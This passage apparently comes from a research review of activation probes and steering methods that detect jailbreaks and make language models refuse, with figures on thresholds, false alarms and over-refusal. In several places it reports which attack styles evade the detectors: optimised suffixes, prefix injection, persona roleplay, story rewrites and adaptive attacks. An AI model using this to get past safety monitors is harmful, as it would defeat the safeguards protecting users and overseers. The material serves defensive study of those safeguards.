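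Kwon tried to make the probe more general by adding a second source of harmful prompts to its training data. The new probe caught more unsafe prompts, but false positives on safe XSTest prompts rose from 12% to 64%. The probe probably learned to associate more kinds of alarming phrasing with harm because the new data added no harmless requests worded in the same ways.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used training data that included such corrections. XSTest pairs safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with unsafe ones such as "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos split its 450 prompts into eight groups, keeping each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart. Each probe was tested on a group left out of its training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which alarming words were harmful in that group.

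On four base models, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. Both had the same examples, so the activations evidently contained information about harm that was hard to get from short sequences of characters or words. Because these models had only been pretrained, the result fits the earlier evidence that much of the ability to recognise harm comes from pretraining.

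The advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound toxic. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded toxic, and up to 3% of ordinary instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of these apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. Even so, contrasting examples improved the probes, but the probes still depended partly on wording.

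### How a detector's threshold is set

The usual way to choose a threshold is to run the detector on a calibration set of harmless prompts and pick a score that only a small share of them exceed. For a target false-positive rate $\alpha$ and a calibration set $C$, the threshold is

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

where $s(x)$ is the score of prompt $x$ and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores fall. With 200 calibration prompts and a target of 5%, the threshold lies just below the tenth-highest score. With a target of 1%, it depends on the top two or three prompts.

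The method assumes that users will write prompts like those in the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this assumption for four detectors that read a model's internals, using twelve families of published jailbreaks on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The detectors included a linear probe, HiddenDetect and MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics), which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues developed to compare a prompt with known examples at each layer.

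MTK's threshold was set to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts that real people sent to a chatbot, the same threshold flagged 11.6% of harmless prompts for Llama-3, 23.6% for Llama-2, 25.2% for Vicuna and 27.2% for Mistral. With only 200 calibration prompts, the true rate might reasonably have been as high as about 9%, but all four results were higher, so chance can't account for them.

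Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts. MTK also uses other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which may have made the calibration prompts look especially normal. Since both kinds of prompt were harmless, the detector was responding to something other than harm. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better on another such collection, though still imperfectly.

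### How a high AUROC can hide a missed attack

When the researchers reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, the false-positive rates returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. It detected almost none of the attacks in some families, even though its AUROC on them was high.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every jailbreak in a family. Suppose it gives every jailbreak in one family a score of 92, while the scores of 100 harmless prompts are spread evenly from 1 to 100. About 92% of the harmless prompts score lower than the jailbreaks, so the AUROC is about 0.92. But a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts has to be above 95, so the detector misses the whole family.

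MTK came close to this case on Llama-2. It had an AUROC of 0.942 against a family of suffix attacks, but at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, it caught only 11.4% of the attacks. At a slightly lower threshold, which flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, it caught every attack, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the first threshold.

The suffix itself caused much of the detection failure. Tehabsim and colleagues placed 850 different harmful requests in the same attack template, with and without a suffix. On Llama-3, MTK caught 96.9% of them without the suffix and 0.7% with it. The requests were identical in both versions, so the change in wording alone caused the drop. A simple measure of how unusual the text was, which does not assess harm, caught all the original suffix attacks on three of the four models.

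Changing MTK's reference examples had similarly large effects. When the researchers replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with prompts shaped like the suffix attacks, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. Average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7% on Llama-3 and from 47.2% to 9.5% on Mistral. A signal that depended only on harm shouldn't vary this much with the style of the examples.

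Of the 16 combinations of four detectors and four models, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% setting. At a target of 1%, the best combination caught an average of 41.6% of attacks per family. The attackers in this study did not try to adapt to the detectors.

### False alarms in a million prompts

Percentages that look small in a test can mean many blocked users. The table applies MTK's measured rates to a million harmless prompts from users like those in ToxicChat.

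| Model | False alarms, threshold set on Dolly | False alarms, threshold set on real users' prompts | Attacks caught at the second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 236,000 | 54,000 | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 116,000 | 32,000 | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 272,000 | 48,000 | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 252,000 | 42,000 | 55.4% |

If the Dolly threshold had worked as intended, it would have produced 50,000 false alarms. The actual number of false alarms matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose the million harmless prompts arrive with 1,000 jailbreaks, spread evenly over the twelve families. On Llama-2, the Dolly threshold would catch 965 of the jailbreaks, but only about one alarm in 246 would be genuine. The second threshold would catch 570, with about one genuine alarm in 96.

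An operator who refused every flagged prompt would therefore mostly turn away harmless users. A 1% false-positive rate would mean wrongly refusing 10,000 of every million harmless prompts. The companies that have published results on activation probes at scale avoid this by sending uncertain cases to a second, slower classifier.

### Activation probes in deployed systems

Anthropic describes such a system in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's activations at every token of the conversation, including the reply. If its score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned copy of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

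$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 55,000 extra checks and 500 refusals per million exchanges. The probe's flag rate is close to MTK's after recalibration, but a probe flag leads to a second check, which uses some computation, rather than directly to a refusal.

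Cunningham and colleagues also report that human testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the whole system, making roughly 198,000 attempts. The testers found one serious weakness, but none of their jailbreaks got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Because the test covered the whole system, it doesn't establish how well the probe would do alone.

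The probe depends on a lot of training data. It learned from artificial conversations generated as in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where a model writes examples guided by written rules about harmful and permitted content. Another fine-tuned classifier labelled the conversations. Each label covers a whole conversation, but harm may appear only near the end, so the team gave more weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. To compare probes, they set the threshold on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so it may partly respond to scientific subject matter.

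Anthropic's summary, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, argues that internal probes are harder to fool than a model's final output and that they complement external classifiers. The paper supports the second claim. The probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than combining two external ones. The first claim is less certain because attacks adapted to JBShield and HiddenDetect evaded both, although those detectors are simpler than Anthropic's probe.

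Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with such attacks. Legitimate security work uses much of the same vocabulary, so this is a demanding test of whether the probes track harm or wording. The training data included harmless security questions that look like attacks, chosen and labelled by experts. The table compares a basic linear probe, the improved probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompts itself.

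| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

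The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short request buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code hardly affects it. The selected probe instead uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. It was trained only on short prompts, so in this case a better design made up for the lack of long training examples. Training an older design on very long prompts also worked, but raised the cost of training 22-fold.

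Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data to work across different kinds of prompt. Rewriting prompts as stories defeated the selected probe more than 40% of the time, and the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. When they set thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

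These findings informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini, and the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that both companies have deployed systems that use a probe first. Their work shows that a model's activations contain a useful signal that takes very little computation to detect. Both teams had to supply extensive examples of what counts as harm, so their work doesn't show that a defender can read the signal without them.

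Developers may be able to reuse some of that work when they update a model. Tsatsos applied probes trained on base models, unchanged, to two later versions of each model. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Thresholds transferred less well between kinds of prompt. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

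### An experiment that would settle the question

To separate harm from wording, researchers would need to vary each while holding the other fixed. They could place matched harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers, as the roleplay study did, and also express each pair in several styles. The two requests should differ only in the words that decide the matter. Let $s(\text{harmful}, w)$ and $s(\text{harmless}, w)$ be a detector's scores for the pair in wording $w$. The effect of harm is the average difference within a wording:

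$$E_{\text{harm}} = \text{mean}_w\left[s(\text{harmful}, w) - s(\text{harmless}, w)\right]$$

The effect of wording is the average size of the change when the same request appears in two different wordings, $w$ and $w'$:

$$E_{\text{wording}} = \text{mean}\,\left|s(\text{request}, w) - s(\text{request}, w')\right|$$

Two imaginary detectors show the contrast.

| Detector | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, wrapped | Harmless, wrapped | Effect of harm | Effect of wording |
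|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Q | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

With a threshold of 5, P flags every wrapped prompt and Q flags only the harmful requests. Many tests contain only plain harmless prompts and wrapped harmful ones, and both detectors would get a perfect score on such a test.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built most of the material for such an experiment. They took harmful requests from 31 public collections and had Claude rewrite each one as an ordinary person might type it, along with a harmless twin. In one pair, the harmful request is about printing "twenty pound notes" and the harmless one is about printing "stage money". When a word kept appearing on one side, they used it on the other side in later pairs. They then put both requests in each pair inside one of 261 jailbreak wrappers, and trained probes on up to a million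 labelled examples.

On all six tasks, which included harmful requests with and without wrappers, probes made fewer errors on larger models. On a task about true and false statements, AUROC rose from 0.82 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 for one with 72 billion. Every model received the same text, so the improvement suggests the probes were using something larger models compute better. This is some evidence that the probes detect meaning, though probes trained on so many pairs could also learn patterns in how the pairs were written.

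Four additions would make the test decisive for refusal directions. First, because Wu and Wei used base models, researchers would need to repeat the work on safety-tuned ones, testing the harmfulness and refusal directions as well as trained probes. Second, they would need to test on sources and wrapper types that were absent from training, and compare every probe with a text-only classifier. Third, they would need to set the threshold in advance on real users' prompts and report how many attacks each detector catches at a 1% false-positive rate. Finally, they would need to swap the measured signal between the two prompts in a pair while the model runs, to see whether its refusals change too.

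If a direction computed from a few hundred prompts passed all of these tests, the defence would largely exist in the model already, and developers could simply read it. If only probes trained on many contrasting pairs passed, the information would be in the model, but extracting it would take considerable work. If even those probes failed on new kinds of wrapper, attackers could expect to keep finding wordings that the signal doesn't cover.

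## Whether the signals can trigger refusal without blocking harmless requests

A signal that tracks harm well may still be useless for causing refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) used the activations of Codestral-Mamba-7B, a programming model with little safety tuning, to separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.00. They then steered the model along the difference between the two groups. Weak steering changed nothing, and as they increased the strength, the output turned to gibberish before the model refused anything. The model had learned hardly any refusal behaviour for steering to bring out.

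The direction that best detects harmful prompts may not trigger refusal when added to the activations, even in a model that does refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a linear probe that detected harmful prompts well, but adding its direction to the activations did not control refusal, whereas adding the difference in means did. A probe can rely on information that later layers don't use.

### The same push for every prompt

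Constant steering adds the same vector to the activations whatever the prompt is. It can be selective only if harmless prompts start further from refusal than jailbreaks do. In the earlier worked example, the average harmless prompt had a projection of 1.4 and a disguised harmful request had 3.6. If the model refuses anything above 5, steering that adds 2 raises these projections to 3.4 and 5.6, so the model refuses only the harmful request. But a harmless question that sounds alarming and starts at 3.2 rises to 5.2, so the model refuses it too.

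Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, rely on a gap between the activations of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B and found that, in deeper layers, prompts with optimised suffixes and persuasive rewrites lay between the harmless and the harmful prompts. Shifting activations moderately towards refusal might therefore make the model refuse jailbreaks while still answering most harmless prompts. However, the plotting method preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the plot doesn't show how wide the gap is.

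Their method pools activations from harmless and harmful prompts at the last token and finds the direction $d$ along which they vary most. It keeps the roughly 5% of the numbers in $d$ with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With $m$ for a mask of ones and zeros that does this, and $\odot$ for multiplying two lists number by number, the new activation is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(d \odot m)$$

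Suppose $d = (0.1, 0.7, -0.7, 0.1)$ and the mask keeps the two largest numbers by absolute value. With $\alpha = 2$, the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (1, 2.4, −0.4, 1). This moves it 1.96 units along $d$, compared with 2 units without the mask, and leaves half of its numbers unchanged. In real models a few numbers also dominate the direction, so changing a small share of them can move the activation nearly as far along it.

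Shen and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters against ten kinds of jailbreak, and report that their method balanced safety and usefulness better than six other defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, changing 5% of the numbers gave almost the same balance as changing all of them. This is evidence about where the signal is, but it also means that the mask did little to spare harmless requests. The trade-off still depends on the strength $\alpha$, and the researchers acknowledge that a high value makes the model refuse more borderline harmless prompts. They measured usefulness on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions that doesn't focus on such cases.

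Rank-one safety injection (ROSI) makes the push permanent by writing the refusal direction into the weights, without fine-tuning. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream, $s$ the refusal direction and $u$ another fixed vector. A rank-one change to $W$ has the form

$$W' = W + \alpha\,s\,u^{\top}, \qquad W'x = Wx + \alpha\,(u \cdot x)\,s$$

The edited matrix adds $s$ to its output for every input $x$, in an amount that depends on $u \cdot x$. An advantage over the other steering methods is that no outside code has to run. But the edited weights contain no threshold, so the edit triggers refusal more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones only to the extent that $u \cdot x$ is larger for harmful prompts or that they were already closer to refusal.

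### One vector to decide and another to refuse

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces conditional activation steering (CAST), which separates the decision to intervene from the intervention itself.

1. From labelled examples, the developer computes a condition vector $c$, which marks the prompts to act on, and a refusal vector $v$.
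2. When a prompt arrives, outside code computes the cosine similarity between $c$ and the prompt's activation $h_c$ at a chosen layer.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the code adds $v$ at one or more layers. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if } \cos(h_c, c) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Take $c = (1, 0)$, $\theta = 0.7$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 5$, with the decision at one layer and the push at a later one.

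| Prompt | Activation at the first layer | Cosine with $c$ | Activation at the later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful request | (4, 3) | 0.80 | (2, 1) → (2, 6) |
| Everyday request | (3, 4) | 0.60 | (1, 1), unchanged |
| Harmless request that sounds alarming | (12, 5) | 0.92 | (2, 1) → (2, 6) |

With CAST, an everyday request gets the same answer it would have had without the defence. A harmless request that crosses the threshold because it sounds alarming is steered towards refusal just as a harmful one is, because no later step can correct the mistake. CAST therefore needs a condition vector that tracks harm rather than wording, and a refusal vector that causes refusal when added.

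Chua and colleagues included CAST in their comparison with HARC, which trains the harm and refusal signals to appear together. Attack success is again scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.632 → 0.589 |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 0.109 → 0.283 | 0.091 → 0.126 |
| Over-refusal on a second set | 0.074 → 0.262 | 0.094 → 0.134 |
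| School mathematics | 0.744 → 0.580 | 0.808 → 0.764 |
| Programming | 0.622 → 0.500 | 0.640 → 0.640 |

On Llama, CAST did more to block harmless requests than to stop attacks. The mathematics score would not have fallen if the condition had ignored mathematics problems, so it must have triggered on many of them. At least part of the failure therefore lay in deciding when to steer, rather than in the steering itself. Results against attacks obfuscated in code hardly improved on either model (0.350 to 0.343 on Llama), as one would expect when the disguise leaves little harm signal in the prompt. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, and a more carefully tuned version of CAST might do better.

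### Steering the reply instead of the prompt

Prefilling had left Qwen2.5-1.5B with almost no refusals. In the main experiment, Kwon tried to restore them by adding the model's harm direction at layer 12 to the prefilled words and the text that followed, but not to the prompt. The model then refused 48% of harmful requests. Random directions of the same length restored refusal for 14% on average, though individual directions ranged from 0% to 60%. When Kwon computed the harm direction from one set of prompts and tested it on another, the rates were 42% for the harm direction and 13% for random ones. The harm direction therefore has an effect of its own, but some of the restored refusals come simply from disturbing the model.

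Steering only the first half of the short reply restored 42% of refusals, as many as steering the whole reply in the same test. Steering only the second half restored 6%, even at double strength. The steering also had to cover the prefilled words, since steering only the words the model itself wrote restored at most 3%.

Harmless requests with the same compliant opening show how selective each version was.

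| What Kwon added | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, reply only | 14% | 3% |
| Harm direction, reply only | 48% | 12% |
| Harm direction, reply only, 1.5 times as strong | 74% | 28% |
| Harm direction, prompt and reply | 58% | 40% |

At twice the original strength, the output became incoherent. In a wider sweep over layers and strengths, the model refused 71% to 83% of harmful requests, but also 40% to 50% of harmless ones. Kwon describes that sweep inconsistently, as steering either every position or only the reply, so position and strength may both have contributed. The direct comparison in the table isolates the effect of position. Adding the harm direction to a harmless prompt makes the model represent the prompt as harmful, whereas steering only the reply leaves its representation of the prompt unchanged.

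These results are compatible with CAST's weak performance. No steering strength along a harm or refusal direction reliably stops most attacks without affecting harmless requests, so something else has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. CAST uses a condition vector for this, which evidently misfired in the tests by Chua and colleagues. Kwon's experiment relies on the model's own undisturbed representation of the prompt, which can only partly distinguish them.

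A different vector worked much better. Kwon took the model's average activations early in replies that refused harmful requests, and subtracted the average from replies in which prefilling made the model comply. Adding this vector to the first half of the reply raised refusals of new harmful requests from about zero to 74%, while a random vector of the same length restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. On Phi-3-mini, the vector restored 69% of refusals of harmful requests, compared with 2% for a random vector.

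Kwon attributes this success to using the model's full state rather than a single direction. But the shift is also a vector added to the activations, so its advantage probably comes from the comparison used to compute it. The harm direction is computed by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, while the shift compares refusing with complying on harmful requests. This removes much of the difference in topic, and the shift may also include the wording of a refusal in progress. That comparison isn't enough by itself, since another vector, which Kwon computed from requests the model refused or answered after a weaker opening, restored at most 7%.

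### Directions from a block's output

The September 2026 work by Bosco and Srinivasan also suggests that where a direction comes from matters more than where it acts. Arditi and colleagues computed their directions from the residual stream, whereas Bosco and Srinivasan used a single block's output before it joins the stream. In a transformer, they used the output of attention. Their main model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, has no attention. It carries information between tokens in a state that it updates as it reads, so they used the output of that update.

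A linear probe scores each prompt once. If the score passes a threshold, the defence adds the refusal direction at eight layers throughout the reply. The researchers trained the probe on harmful prompts and on safe prompts that sound harmful, and placed both kinds in jailbreak wrappers. The probe flagged 78% of the wrapped safe prompts before the researchers added them to the training data, and none afterwards.

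The next table gives attack success on Falcon-Mamba for three types of jailbreak. Prefix injection resembles prefilling, but the attacker works through the prompt.

| Defence | Prefix injection | Persona roleplay | Fictional framing | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 81.5% | 87% | 12% |
| CAST, direction from the residual stream | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| Block-output direction, every prompt | 5% | 30% | 16.5% | 86% |
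| Block-output direction, flagged prompts only | 5% | 30% | 16.5% | 12% |

The bottom two rows show that the direction produces the refusals, while the probe confines them to flagged prompts. The version of CAST tested here used the same probe as the new defence, so only the direction differed. Its result needs careful reading because under 10% of its replies to harmful prompts were coherent, and the judge counted gibberish as compliance. At its best strength, CAST lowered the success of prefix injection to 41%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the new defence's 5%.

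Prefix injection's success rate also fell on the other models, from 98% to 14% on Mistral-7B, from 25% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 47.5% to 27.5% on RWKV-6, a recurrent model. On Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with Falcon-Mamba's design, it fell from 31.7% to 0% or 5%, depending on which output the researchers used. A direction from one design can also work on another. After Bosco and Srinivasan fitted a linear map between the activations of Llama and Falcon-Mamba, Llama's direction lowered the success rate on Falcon-Mamba from 97% to 28.5%.

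### Is the residual stream the wrong place to defend?

Bosco and Srinivasan kept the size of the push fixed and changed either the source of the direction or the place where the push was applied, so that they could separate the effects of the two.

| Direction computed from | Push applied to | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block output | Block output | 6% | 15% |
| Block output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
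| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The match between the first two rows follows largely from arithmetic. If $x$ is the residual stream before the block, $y$ the block's output and $\alpha u$ the push, then

$$x + (y + \alpha u) = (x + y) + \alpha u$$

Adding a fixed vector just before the sum or just after it gives the same result. On Mistral, an MLP comes between the two points, which may explain the small difference there. A defender can therefore keep steering the residual stream, but may do better with a direction taken from elsewhere.

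A good direction is harder to find in the running sum because the sum includes contributions from every earlier layer, including differences in topic and format. Its activations are also much larger, about 28 times as long as the attention outputs on Mistral. A push of the same relative size is therefore that much larger in absolute terms, and the model's text breaks down sooner.

The residual direction performed poorly partly because of how strongly it was applied. In a sweep with 40 prompts on Llama, steering weakly along it cut attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and left the text coherent. Steering along the attention-output direction at the same place got attack success no lower than 20% before the text became less coherent. The sample is too small to rank the two directions, but it shows that a residual direction can work on Llama. Arditi and colleagues also triggered refusal with a residual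 direction in 13 models. The advantage of the block output is clearest on Falcon-Mamba and less certain for transformers.

The new defence also did little better than a much simpler one, which returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fires. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two, and both stopped every attack in that test. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the undefended model refused 32.5%, the steered model 46.3% and the model with the fixed refusal 47.5%. The probe had wrongly flagged 21% of those prompts, and the steered model refused 94% of the flagged ones, so steering rarely corrected the probe's mistakes. The researchers therefore present the method as evidence about where models represent refusal, not as a better defence.

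### Persona roleplay and longer replies

Persona roleplay remained a problem because steering changed how replies began more reliably than how they continued. Of 200 steered replies on Falcon-Mamba, 169 opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 before steering. In at least 28 of them, the model then returned to the persona and complied. On Mistral, steering raised the success rate of roleplay from 63.5% to 78%.

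Bosco and Srinivasan therefore computed a second direction for the change the persona made to the activations. On Falcon-Mamba, adding only the refusal direction at a single layer left the success rate of roleplay attacks at 38%, and suppressing only the persona direction left it at 79.5%. Doing both lowered it to 17.5%. Against a stronger persona attack on Mistral, the combination lowered the success rate from 97% to 5%, while neither change alone lowered it below 77%.

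The location of the intervention matters here because the effect of removing a component depends on what the activation contains at that point. Adding a fixed vector, by contrast, has the same effect before or after the attention output is added to the residual stream. In Mistral's attention output, the persona and refusal directions for the stronger attack were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.02. In the residual stream, their cosine was 0.76, so removing the persona component also removed much of the added refusal, and the attack succeeded every time. This is the best evidence for intervening at the attention output rather than only computing a direction there.

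The remedy did not work on other model designs. On RWKV-6, the probe missed every harmful prompt in the persona wrapper, and applying both changes regardless of the probe's output raised attack success from 19% to 57%. On Zamba2, attack success rose from 0% to 8.3%.

The defence had a more general weakness with longer replies. The main tests stopped after 64 tokens, or about 50 words. When Bosco and Srinivasan let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens, the attack success rate under the defence rose from 5% to 17.5% for prefix injection and from 30% to 55% for roleplay. Only 10.5% and 23.5% of those replies, respectively, were coherent. No steering strength they tried both stopped attacks and kept the longer text readable. Kwon's experiments make it plausible that steering only the opening of a reply could avoid this breakdown, but the model wrote just 18 tokens of its own in those experiments, too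 few to show whether it would apologise and then comply.

An informed attacker can also target the probe, so using one still involves a trade-off between security and usefulness. On Mistral, suffixes optimised against the steering raised attack success from 3.7% to 15.3% when the probe decided whether to steer. With steering always on, attack success stayed at 2.3%, but the model refused 69% of harmless prompts.

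Computing a refusal direction in advance creates some of these difficulties, because the developer must choose the examples, the layer and the place to measure. TERM, a method from November 2026, needs no preset refusal direction. Such a method can avoid errors in computing one, but it must still stop attacks without refusing harmless requests.

### A test of control

The decisive experiment would steer without any probe. Researchers would apply the same push to matched harmful and harmless requests in the same wrappers. If $R(\alpha)$ is the refusal rate at strength $\alpha$, the selectivity of a direction is

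$$S(\alpha) = \left[R_{\text{harmful}}(\alpha) - R_{\text{harmful}}(0)\right] - \left[R_{\text{harmless}}(\alpha) - R_{\text{harmless}}(0)\right]$$

A push's selectivity is how much it raises refusals of harmful requests minus how much it raises refusals of harmless ones. If it raises refusals from 10% to 70% for harmful requests and from 5% to 25% for harmless ones, its selectivity is 40 percentage points. A direction that makes the model refuse everything scores low, even if it stops many attacks. The test should compare directions from the residual stream, from block outputs and from the contrast between refusing and complying, each at its own best strength, with random vectors as a control. Researchers would need to choose those strengths on separate prompts. They would also need to let the model finish its replies, so that they don't count gibberish or a disclaimer followed by compliance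 as a refusal.

A second experiment would add the same probe to every method and use a fixed refusal message as the baseline. To improve on this baseline, steering would have to stop more attacks at the same rate of over-refusal, or answer some of the harmless requests that the probe wrongly flags. The latter is more promising, because a steered model could still answer a flagged request, which a fixed message can never do.
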